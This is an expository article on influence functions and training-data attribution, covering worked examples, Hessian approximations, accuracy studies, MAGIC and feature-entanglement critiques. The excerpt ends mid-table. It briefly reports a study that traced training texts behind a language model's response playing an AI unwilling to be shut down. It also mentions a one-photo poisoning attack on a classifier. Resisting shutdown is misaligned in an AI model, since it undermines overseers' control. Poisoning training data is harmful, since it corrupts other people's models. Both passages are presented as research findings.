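*I*(*z*, *z*_test) = −∇*L*(*z*_test, θ₀)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ₀)

A positive score means that giving the training example more weight would raise the test loss, so the example is harmful to this prediction, while a negative score means it is helpful. Multiplying the score by −1/*n* gives the predicted change in test loss from deleting the example. Many later papers reverse the sign, so that helpful examples score positive.

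### A mean of five numbers

Suppose a model with one parameter, θ, has to summarize the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss on each number *x* is (*x* − θ)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4.

For the number 10, the gradient at θ = 4 is 2(4 − 10) = −12, and the Hessian is 2. Extra weight on 10 therefore moves the estimate by 12/2 = 6 per unit of ε, so deleting it (ε = −1/5) should move the estimate by −1.2. The mean of the remaining four numbers is 2.5, so the true change is −1.5.

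The gap comes from the term that Koh and Liang dropped. The formula divides by the curvature of all five losses, but only four remain after the deletion, which lowers the curvature from 2 to 1.6. Restoring the missing term gives a predicted change of −2.4/1.6 = −1.5, which is exact.

For a mean of *n* numbers, the formula gives (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true change, so the error would be negligible with 55,000 examples. The formula's error can still be large for a model with many parameters. For example, if only one email in a training set contains a certain word, that email supplies nearly all the curvature for the word's weight, however many other emails there are.

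The table adds a test example with the value 5. Its loss is 1 when the estimate is 4.

| Number deleted | Predicted change in estimate | True change in estimate | Predicted change in test loss | True change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +0.75 | −1.2 | −0.94 |
| 2 | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.75 |
| 3 | +0.2 | +0.25 | −0.4 | −0.44 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.2 | −1.5 | +2.4 | +5.25 |

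The formula ranks the five numbers correctly, but it predicts less than half of the true rise in loss from deleting 10. Part of this error is new and arises because the formula treats the test loss as a straight line, although the loss curves upwards as the estimate moves away from 5.

Adding up the predicted effects of deleting single examples doesn't give the right effect for a group, either. For 4 and 10, the predictions add up to a drop of 1.2 in the estimate, but deleting both would lower it by 2. Koh and Liang left open how to measure the effect of a large group, such as all the patients from one hospital.

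### Origins in robust statistics

Statisticians developed this calculation to find out how easily a few unusual observations could distort an estimate. If the 10 in the example were 1,000, the mean would rise from 4 to 202, but the median would stay at 3. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) studies "essentially the first derivative of an estimator". This derivative grows without limit for the mean as an observation moves away from the others, but it has a limit for the median, which makes the median robust.

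In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (1980), Cook and Weisberg used the idea to check fitted models. A few cases can dominate a least-squares regression, so that it reflects their peculiarities more than the general relationship between the variables. Cook and Weisberg wanted analysts to find such cases and decide whether to keep them. Koh and Liang take their formula for how the parameters change from Cook and Weisberg's 1982 book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression*.

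The datasets in this early work were so small that analysts could often calculate the effect of a deletion exactly. One example in the 1980 paper had 24 cases and ten parameters. The approximation is also called the infinitesimal jackknife. Statisticians mostly used it to prove results about very large samples, according to *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018). Giordano and colleagues proved limits on its error for datasets of finite size, and found that it could be ten times faster than refitting a model repeatedly.

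In *Assessment of Local Influence*, Cook (1986) doubted that Hampel's influence curve was a good basis for diagnosing single cases. One difficulty was that an analyst had to choose a norm, a rule for reducing the changes in many parameters to one number. Koh and Liang avoid this choice by measuring the change in loss on one test example at a time, which is already a single number. This also suits neural networks, where a change in one of a million weights is hard to interpret.

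Because of the problem it was designed for, the method handles one example at a time, assumes a model with a single best fit, and tends to give outliers extreme scores. In logistic regression with two classes, an example's gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the wrong label. This factor is 0.01 for an example whose correct label got 99% probability, and 0.9 for one whose correct label got 10%.

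That is useful for finding errors in the data, but it can make an ordinary prediction harder to understand, because the same few odd examples may rank near the top for many predictions. In a test on language models, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, rescaled every gradient to the same length to stop outliers from dominating the scores.

### Why a similar example can be harmful

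A simpler way to explain a prediction by examples is to show the training images most similar to the test image. Koh and Liang compared influence with similarity, using logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the inverse Hessian out of the influence formula, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test 7, and every 1 appeared to harm it, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the similarity between two images. When they included the inverse Hessian, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful.

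An example with two pixels shows how this can happen. Suppose the pixels are usually bright together, so that the Hessian has 2s on its diagonal and 1s elsewhere. A training image of a 7 has pixel values of 0.3 and 0.9. Multiplying these by the inverse Hessian gives −0.1 and 0.5, so counting this image more heavily in training lowers the model's weight on the first pixel and raises its weight on the second. The model then becomes less sure that a test image with only the first pixel bright is a 7, even though the training image is also a 7 and has some brightness in that pixel.

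Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. An example has more influence if it pulls the parameters in a direction that hardly affects the loss on the rest of the data, because the parameters move easily in that direction.

### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

The logistic regression model for all ten digits has 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries, which a computer can store. For a network with a million parameters, even storing the Hessian is difficult, and inverting it would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations.

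Koh and Liang never compute the inverse. The influence score only needs the inverse multiplied by one list of numbers, the gradient of the test loss. They compute this product once for each test example:

*s* = *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*_test, θ₀)

The score of any training example is then the negative of the dot product of *s* and that example's gradient. Scoring the whole training set takes one gradient per example.

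To find *s*, they use Hessian-vector products. For any list of numbers *v*, the product *Hv* gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction *v*. A method from 1994 computes *Hv* exactly, in about the time it takes to compute one gradient, without writing out *H*. Two methods can then use such products to compute the product of *H*'s inverse with a vector.

The conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve large systems of equations, computes *H*⁻¹*v* by finding the *t* that minimizes ½*t*ᵀ*Ht* − *v*ᵀ*t*. The gradient of this expression is *Ht* − *v*, which is zero when *t* = *H*⁻¹*v*. In exact arithmetic the method needs at most as many steps as there are parameters, and it usually gets close much sooner. But every step uses the Hessian of the full training loss, so it has to go through all the training examples.

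Stochastic estimation needs only one randomly chosen example per step. It relies on a series that also works for ordinary numbers. If *a* is between 0 and 2, then

1/*a* = 1 + (1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)² + …

For *a* = 0.5, the running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they approach 2. The matrix version starts with *v*. Each step multiplies the current estimate by (*I* − *H*), where *I* is the identity matrix, and adds *v*. Koh and Liang replace *H* with the Hessian of the loss on one random training example. This makes each step noisy but correct on average, so they repeat the procedure several times and average the results. They also scale the loss down where necessary, because the series diverges if the curvature is too large.

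In the MNIST experiment, ten repeats of 5,000 steps gave accurate scores. This took 50,000 Hessian-vector products in total, while a single step of conjugate gradients takes 55,000, one for each training example. One repeat gave noisier scores but still identified the most influential examples.

The series converges slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat. With *a* = 0.001, the total should reach 1,000, but after 1,000 steps it has reached only about 632. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, note that the procedure can take thousands of steps, and that stopping early shrinks the contribution of the flat directions most. They found these directions essential for good influence estimates. They speed up the series with an approximation of the Hessian that takes little compute.

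### When the assumptions fail

A deep network's training loss is non-convex, and training often stops before reaching even a local minimum. There, the loss may be almost flat in some directions and curve downwards in others, which makes the inverse Hessian useless or misleading. Along a direction with curvature 0.0001, it multiplies the example's gradient by 10,000. Along one with curvature −0.005, it multiplies the gradient by −200, so the estimated parameter change is in the wrong direction.

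Damping adds a constant, λ, to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, the factor of 10,000 falls to 99 and the factor of −200 becomes 200. A direction with a curvature of 1 hardly changes, as its factor falls from 1 to 0.99. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes damping as the standard practical remedy and links its strength to how close the parameters must stay to their trained values. With damping, the score instead estimates how the model would change if training also penalized moving away from the current parameters.

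Unfinished training causes a second problem, because the gradient of the training loss isn't zero where training stopped. Koh and Liang considered a single Newton step from that point, which moves the parameters to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss. The step changes the parameters by an amount that is the same whichever example gets extra weight, plus ε times the usual influence on the parameters. Comparisons between training examples should therefore still be valid, as long as the network is close to a minimum.

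They tested the method by deleting training examples, retraining, and comparing the true change in test loss with the predicted one. For logistic regression on the ten digits, they used a misclassified test image and the 500 training images with the largest scores. The predicted and true changes matched closely with both conjugate gradients and stochastic estimation.

The neural network in this test had seven sets of convolutional layers but only 2,616 parameters, and it was trained on a tenth of the MNIST training images to make retraining feasible. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, and its Hessian needed damping. The correlation between predicted and true changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential training images.

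This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Koh and Liang started each retraining run from the trained weights and continued for 30,000 steps, which kept the network near its old solution. A network trained from new random weights might have reached a different solution, whether or not the image was deleted. A correlation also measures whether the predicted changes rise and fall with the true ones, not whether they are the right size. In larger networks, even with their improved estimator, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation with retraining of only about 0.5 in many settings.

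The experiment with the small network didn't test the assumption that second derivatives exist, because the network used a smooth activation function. Koh and Liang tested it with a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier whose loss has a sharp bend like a ReLU's. The loss is a straight line on either side of the bend, so its second derivative is zero there and doesn't show how close an example is to the bend. Influence scores based on this loss greatly overestimated the effect of deleting training examples. Koh and Liang then kept the same trained weights but rounded off the bend when calculating the scores. The correlation with retraining was 0.95, and 0.91 with a much rounder curve.

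### Two ways to recognize a fish

Koh and Liang also used influence scores to compare two models that gave the same correct answer. Both learned to tell dogs from fish using 900 ImageNet photographs of each. One was Inception v3 with a newly trained top layer, and the other was an SVM with a radial basis function kernel, which classifies a picture by how close its pixels are to those of the training pictures.

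For a test photograph of a clownfish, training images had almost no influence on the SVM's prediction unless their pixels were similar to the photograph's. Among the similar images, fish mostly helped the prediction and dogs mostly harmed it. With Inception, influence depended much less on pixel similarity. The two most helpful training images showed the distinctive features of clownfish, and some photographs of dogs were also among the most helpful.

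Koh and Liang trained only Inception's top layer on the 1,800 photographs and froze the rest of the network, so they were in effect explaining a linear probe on its last hidden layer, where the assumptions behind influence functions hold. The scores don't show which images led the frozen layers to recognize a clownfish's stripes.

### Tracing errors to the training data

In another experiment, Koh and Liang deliberately skewed the training data of a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The model was a logistic regression with 127 inputs, trained on about 20,000 patients. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the 21 who had not, so three of the remaining four children had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many of the children in the test set.

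Influence scores revealed the problem. For a randomly chosen child whose outcome the model predicted wrongly, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had returned to hospital pushed the model towards its mistake, and the fourth pushed against it. The problem was hard to see from the model's weights, because 14 inputs had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child.

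Koh and Liang also calculated how the test loss would change if they slightly altered each input in those four training records. The input that marked the patient as a child accounted for much of their influence. The fault was easy to find because no other training patients were marked as children. In real data, thousands of examples may contribute to an error, each with a small influence.

The third use was to find wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 emails in a spam dataset and trained a logistic regression on the emails' words. They simulated a person who checks emails in a chosen order and corrects any wrong labels. To choose the order, they calculated each email's influence on its own loss, which estimates how badly the model would do on that email if it were trained without it.

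Checking the emails with the most influence on themselves found the flipped labels sooner and restored more of the model's accuracy than checking those with the highest training loss or checking at random. This is probably because a model can fit a wrong label, especially if the email contains rare words. The training loss on that email is then low, but it would be high if the model had not trained on it. Real labelling errors may be harder to find than random ones, because people tend to make them on ambiguous emails.

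Influence functions can also expose a security weakness. Koh and Liang found that an imperceptible change to one training photograph could make the dog-and-fish classifier misclassify a chosen test image in 57% of 591 cases.

### What the other methods cannot show

DeepLIFT could show that a classifier labeled a husky a wolf because of the snow around it, and a probe could show which layers make snow easy to detect. Of the three methods, only influence scores could help find the training photographs from which the model learned to associate snow with wolves. Someone could then replace those photographs or add pictures of wolves on grass.

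Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) argue in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* that influence functions matter most when a decision depends on how several words relate, because an attribution map scores each word separately. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It correctly decided that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary".

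The training examples that most supported this answer were pairs of sentences with many of the same words. One pair repeated the same sentence, and another matched "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". This suggests that BERT relied on shared words rather than the grammar of the passive. That shortcut would fail if the second sentence swapped the secretary and the manager.

Influence scores and attribution scores also agreed less on this task than on a simpler one. When BERT judged whether film reviews were positive, training examples that contained the word with the highest attribution score tended to have more influence on the prediction. For pairs of sentences, such examples tended to have less influence. The two methods measure different things, so the disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong.

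Han and colleagues checked the influence scores by retraining. Removing the 10% of training examples that the scores ranked as most supportive of BERT's predictions lowered its average confidence in them by 11.6% for pairs of sentences and by 6.0% for reviews, while removing a random 10% changed it by +0.1% and −1.7%. Each test removed 1,000 of 10,000 training examples, and most of BERT's layers were frozen. The results support the scores for large groups of examples, but can't show whether the top-ranked example is actually the most influential.

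## How accurate influence scores are in large networks

Koh and Liang checked influence scores against retraining in a very small neural network. In larger networks, the scores are often only weakly related to the changes researchers measure when they delete a training example and retrain. Researchers disagree about whether the problem is the scores, the retraining or the comparison between them.

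### Tests on deeper and wider networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) began with networks small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. They trained these networks on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each. They used rank correlation to compare the influence scores with the results of retraining. The correlation is 1 if both put the training examples in the same order.

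With one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. The researchers used the exact inverse Hessian, so errors in estimating it can't explain these drops.

They then tested image classifiers trained with weight decay. For each classifier, they took the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss, and retrained the network without each of the 40 most influential training images in turn. The table shows the rank correlations.

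| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang's small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG-13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from a single test image, so small differences mean little, but the decline from the smallest network to the largest is clear. Weight decay did not always help. VGG-13's correlation for the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image was 0.63 with it and 0.73 without it.

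For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images. This result is weak evidence about the scores, because the retraining was itself unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more passes through the data without deleting anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68. A change that large could easily mask the effect of deleting one image out of 1.2 million.

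In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width. They point out that the earlier study reported no statistical tests. However, they retrained only the top layer, for which the loss is convex, so their experiment may have missed problems that arise in the layers below. They too found poor correlations in larger networks, so the two studies disagree mainly about small ones.

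Epifano and colleagues also object to rank correlation as a measure. They show two networks that both scored about 0.85, even though the predicted changes matched the true ones, apart from their scale, in one network and clearly did not in the other. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (2023) notes that some reported failures can depend on how researchers evaluate the scores.

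### Why the scores and retraining disagree

The formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reached it, and that deleting an example moves the parameters only slightly. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) measures how much each assumption contributes to the disagreement.

A deep network can reach a similarly low loss with many sets of parameters. Retraining from scratch can lead to a set far from the current one, whereas the influence formula only describes a shift near the current one. Damping restricts this shift further by penalizing movement away from the trained parameters. If training stopped early, retraining also mixes the effect of deleting training data with that of training for longer.

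The example of the five numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose the estimate starts at 0, and each training step adds a tenth of the sum of the differences between the numbers and the current estimate. The first step takes the estimate to 2 and the second takes it to 3. Training stops there, short of the mean of 4. The effect of deleting the number 1 then depends on how we measure it:

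| Measure | Change from the estimate of 3 |
|---|---|
| Influence formula | +0.4 |
| Continue from 3 to the minimum without the 1 | +1.75 |
| Repeat the same two steps from 0 without the 1 | +0.04 |
| Proximal Bregman response | +0.5 |

Removing the number 1 and continuing to the minimum gives an estimate of 4.75, but the estimate would have risen by 1 even with the 1 included. Repeating the two steps without the 1 barely changes the estimate, because the 1 pulled it up from 0 in the first step and down from 2 in the second. The influence formula uses only the gradient at 3, where the 1 pulls the estimate down.

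The last row is the quantity that Bae and colleagues propose as the real target of influence scores. To compute the proximal Bregman response function, we start from the trained parameters, θ₀, wherever training stopped. We then look for parameters that make the loss on the chosen example worse while keeping the network's predictions, and the parameters themselves, close to what they were. The response is the θ that minimizes

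(1/*n*) Σ *Dᵢ*(θ, θ₀) + ε*L*(*z*, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

where ε = −1/*n* stands for deleting the example *z*, and λ is the damping. *Dᵢ*, the Bregman divergence, measures how far the prediction for training example *i* has moved. It is the loss at the new prediction minus the loss we would expect by extending a straight line from the old one. In the example, *Dᵢ* is (θ − 3)². Without damping, we minimize (θ − 3)² − (θ − 1)²/5, which gives θ = 3.5.

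With a cross-entropy loss, keeping *Dᵢ* small amounts to training the network on its own predicted probabilities instead of the original labels. The trained parameters are already optimal for that task, so unfinished training is no longer a problem.

Bae and colleagues tested five networks on a tenth of MNIST, deleting one random training image at a time. Influence scores correlated with the Bregman response at 0.81 to 0.99, depending on the network. Their correlation with the results of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, and with those of continued training from −0.28 to 0.51. Each network had only 20 deletions, so the retraining figures are noisy, but the contrast is large. In a small language model, unfinished training contributed most to the disagreement.

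The high correlations are less impressive than they look, because the damped formula is by construction a linear approximation of the Bregman response. In practice, researchers usually replace the Hessian with the related Gauss–Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the resulting score is the exact influence for the Bregman response, but only for an infinitely small change in an example's weight. The experiments confirm that the approximation still works when an example is removed entirely, but they can't show whether the Bregman response is what people want to know.

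The Bregman response is enough for some purposes, such as finding wrong labels. If a network can only get worse on one email by changing many of its other predictions, that email probably agrees with the rest of the data. The response is much weaker for explaining how a network came to its prediction. For the classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because of the snow, the response to one photograph shows how the finished classifier would change if it had to do worse on that photograph and keep its other predictions. The classifier might have learned to rely on snow even without that photograph, and only retraining without it, or an accurate prediction of the result, could show whether it would have.

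### Deleting groups of examples

Since one example seldom matters much in a large dataset, a researcher may learn more from deleting a group of examples, such as everything that came from one source. The simplest way to estimate the effect is to add up the influence scores of the group's members. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that these sums correlated well with the true effects of deletion.

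In one case study, Koh, Ang and colleagues took texts that automatic rules had labelled for a task about chemicals and diseases, and grouped the texts by rule. A rule's influence correlated with how many texts it had labelled, but not with how accurate its labels were. The researchers concluded that people who write such rules should concentrate on covering more texts.

The sums become less accurate as the group grows. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) corrects them in two ways. First, it divides the sum by the share of the data that remains. For the five numbers, fully trained to the mean of 4, the separate predictions for deleting 4 and 10 add up to −1.2. Dividing by three-fifths gives −2, the exact change. Second, it adds a term for groups whose curvature differs from the average. This term is zero here because every number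 has the same curvature.

The added term matters most for large groups because it grows with the square of the group's share of the data. For logistic regression on MNIST with half of the training images deleted, it improved the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results by over 55%. In deep networks, neither the simple sums nor the corrected estimates were accurate.

### Language models with up to 52 billion parameters

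The Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) avoided computing this matrix in full by using an approximation called EK-FAC. They calculated influence scores for four language models, the smallest of which had 810 million parameters.

EK-FAC treats each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC replaces this part with a product of two matrices of a million entries each, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Another pass through the data then corrects the curvature in each direction. The inverse is easy to compute because it only requires inverting the two small matrices, or rescaling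 along their main directions.

The most influential texts for the smallest model often shared little more than a phrase with its response, while those for the largest were more often related in theme. In one response, a model played an AI that did not want to be shut down. An influential text for the smallest model contained the words "continue existing" but was otherwise unrelated. One for the largest model described an AI with humanlike emotions and a survival instinct. But even in the largest model, reversing the order of two key phrases in a training text could remove nearly all of its influence.

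Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the Bregman response instead of retraining models without the texts. They also searched only part of the training data and measured influence only through the fully connected layers. We therefore can't conclude that the largest model would have answered differently without the texts about AI.

Analysing only the fully connected layers may reduce accuracy somewhat. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested EK-FAC on a very small language model. Its accuracy score was 0.612 with all the analysed layers and 0.523 with the fully connected ones alone. Preparing the matrices took a little over an hour either way. The paper is mainly about tracing the outputs of a fine-tuned model, one trained further on a smaller dataset, back to its original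 training data.

Other researchers have tried to estimate the inverse Hessian more accurately, as Wang and colleagues did, or to avoid the Hessian. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* describes a method that makes small random changes to the trained parameters and measures whether the losses on a training example and a test example rise and fall together. As of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described the original form of influence functions as performing poorly in practice.

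### Differentiating through the whole training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate how the weight given to each training example affects every step of training. They fix the network's starting parameters and the order of the data, so the final network depends only on the weights of the examples. They then use the chain rule to find the derivative of the test loss with respect to each example's weight.

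In the first of the two training steps in the earlier example, the number 1 adds 0.1 to the estimate. The second step halves that contribution to 0.05, but the estimate is 2 by then, so the 1 also pulls it down by 0.1. The 1's total contribution is −0.05, so the method predicts that deleting it would raise the estimate by 0.05. The true change is 0.04, while the influence formula gave 0.4.

Training a large network takes too many steps to store them all. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose training data for robots, says that MAGIC saves a few checkpoints and recomputes the steps between them. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that, for a run of *T* steps, this takes *T* + *T* log *T* training steps and memory for about log *T* saved states.

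Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by deleting random sets of training examples, retraining with the same starting parameters and data order, and comparing the predicted and true test losses. With 1% of CIFAR-10 deleted, the rank correlation for a ResNet-9 was 0.96, while existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than guessing. The comparison favours MAGIC somewhat, because the other methods estimate the average change over many training runs rather than the change in one particular run.

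MAGIC takes three to five times as long to explain one prediction as it takes to train the network, or about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10. EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC for a single prediction, but its computing time hardly grows with the number of predictions. MAGIC has to go back through the whole training run for each prediction, so explaining 1,000 predictions would take as long as training the network 3,000 to 5,000 times.

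In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this computation. A single backward pass can measure a weighted mixture of many test losses, so they chose a few informative mixtures and estimated the separate scores from those. The table gives the rank correlations with retraining for 500 test examples after they deleted 1% of the training data. They fine-tuned the 92-million-parameter language model on short stories.

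| Backward passes through training | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC, one per test example) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Using a fifth of the passes therefore loses about half the accuracy. MAGIC also becomes less accurate as more data is deleted, because it is a straight-line approximation. With 5% of CIFAR-10 deleted, its correlation fell to 0.78.

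MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the examples' weights must not make the derivative jump. Many standard training procedures fail this condition, and *MathaMAGICal* found that whether the scores are valid depends on the training recipe. Ilyas and Engstrom could often fix the problem by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the network learned in those steps. Their language-model tests, like those of Chen and colleagues, covered only fine-tuning, so the high correlations don't show how well the method would trace what a large model learned from its original training data.

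### What in a text carries its influence

Even a perfectly accurate score is one number for a whole training example, so it doesn't show which aspect of the example mattered. If a sentence about Paris influences a model's answer about the capital of France, the cause could be the fact it states, the word "Paris" or the form of the sentence. To test this, Sindlinger and colleagues trained language models twice, once on a full collection of texts and once without the sentences that contained a chosen property. For only the cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, they checked whether the influence scores pointed to the deleted sentences.

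One property was the grammar of words like "himself", as in "The boy hurt himself". To isolate it, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on an incorrect version ("The boy hurt herself") from its influence on the correct one. In their largest model, at most 30% of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property. The figure reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars". A standard keyword search scored 100% on "himself" but did worse than influence scores on most other properties.

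Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026) that supports this interpretation. Removing influential sentences that didn't contain the tested grammatical pattern lowered a model's accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

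The results were weaker for facts. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22%, overlapping with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to their rescaling of gradients, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

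The models may also have learned facts less directly than the test assumes. Deleting the sentences that supported the facts lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some answers may have come from how often a name appears, so a sentence mentioning only Paris could have contributed to the answer.

Sindlinger and colleagues also review studies of larger models. In models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, a document supporting the fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Kowal and colleagues (2026) suggest that part of the problem is what researchers measure. When they measured influence on the loss, they mostly found texts that shared general concepts with the test example. They found the relevant texts more directly by measuring influence on a specific concept, but this requires the researcher to choose the concept in advance.

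## The criticism that the features are already entangled

An influence score doesn't show which aspect of a training example mattered. Some critics blame limits like this on the way people train networks. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Ordinary training rewards a network for accurate predictions, not for keeping its features separate.
2. So the features of a trained network overlap, sharing units or directions.
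3. A post-hoc method leaves the network as it is.
4. So a post-hoc method can only describe mixtures of features, however tidy its labels and scores look.

The step from 1 to 2 is the weakest. Features can overlap if nothing rewards keeping them separate, but they might not. Training never rewarded AlexNet for giving concepts their own units, yet its units matched far more concepts than random directions did.

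### Who makes the argument

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* gives the fullest version of this criticism for image networks. It argues against naming single units because a unit that matches a concept may not hold all the network's information about that concept. According to the paper, there is also "no reason to believe" that a layer will gather a concept's examples in one region, which is an assumption of methods that use a linear classifier.

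The last layer of a classifier is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the layer before it towards making the network's output classes linearly separable. For other concepts, such as "bed" in a network that classifies scenes, a researcher can test for linear separability by fitting a probe and checking its error on held-out images.

Chen, Bei and Rudin argue that even a low error would not be enough. They took a ResNet-18 trained on scenes and compared its activations for images of seven concepts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Images of different concepts had an average similarity of about 0.74. They then trained a version with an extra loss that trained particular units to classify the concepts. The average stayed at about 0.74, so learning to classify the concepts had not made their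 activations less similar.

A high cosine similarity can also come from an offset that all the activations share. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but the second unit separates them perfectly. The paper notes this problem and measures similarity in a layer with batch normalization, which centres the activations. But the concept images were cropped objects from a different collection than the training scenes, so their activations may still have shared an offset.

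*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems, makes the milder claim that separate features are "not guaranteed" in standard networks. Its example is a unit that responds to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs make the broadest version of this argument. They call training for prediction alone the "root cause" of problems with probes, sparse autoencoders, attribution methods and the written reasoning of language models. Overlapping features are only part of their complaint. They also object to attribution methods, for example, because ordinary training doesn't teach a network how to respond when part of the input is missing. They accept that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but say that nothing guarantees it.

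Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single units are a poor way to divide up a network. They also suggest that training only for performance and interpreting the result afterwards may not be the best strategy. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that probes and saliency methods can mislead when researchers apply them directly to raw activations.

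Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, describe ordinary networks as forming "highly enmeshed" clusters. This sounds like the same criticism, but the clusters are made of weights, not features. They divided the units on both sides of a layer's weights into groups, then measured what share of the total squared weight connected units in the same group. With two groups, chance would give 0.5, and a network trained on CIFAR-10 reached about 0.6. Two groups of equal size would give 0.6 if every weight within a group were only 22% larger than every weight between groups. The measure doesn't show whether two features share a direction, and the paper discusses none of the four methods.

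A score of 0.6 is also above chance. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) compared trained networks with copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. Large ImageNet classifiers were reliably easier to divide into groups than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. A mid-sized network given ordinary training on CIFAR-10 showed no more grouping than it had with its random starting weights. Together the two studies suggest that training often produces some grouping, but nothing close to independent parts.

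### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues give a better reason to expect overlap. They trained very small networks to squeeze a list of feature values, *x*, into a smaller number of units, *h*, and then restore the list:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction that stores one feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that, in the same kind of network, these directions can all be at right angles to each other as long as the network stores no more features than it has units. If it stores more, some directions have to overlap.

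For three features that are equally important and equally rare, the best way to use two units is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart. If the features have the values *A*, *B* and *C*, the two units hold

*A*(1, 0) + *B*(−½, √3/2) + *C*(−½, −√3/2)

To read the first feature, the network measures how far the activations lie along its direction. The cosine of 120 degrees is −½, so the result is

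*A* − *B*/2 − *C*/2

This is exact when only the first feature is active. The table shows the other cases, assuming each active feature has the value 1.

| Active features | Reading for *A* | Reading for *B* | Reading for *C* | Output after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
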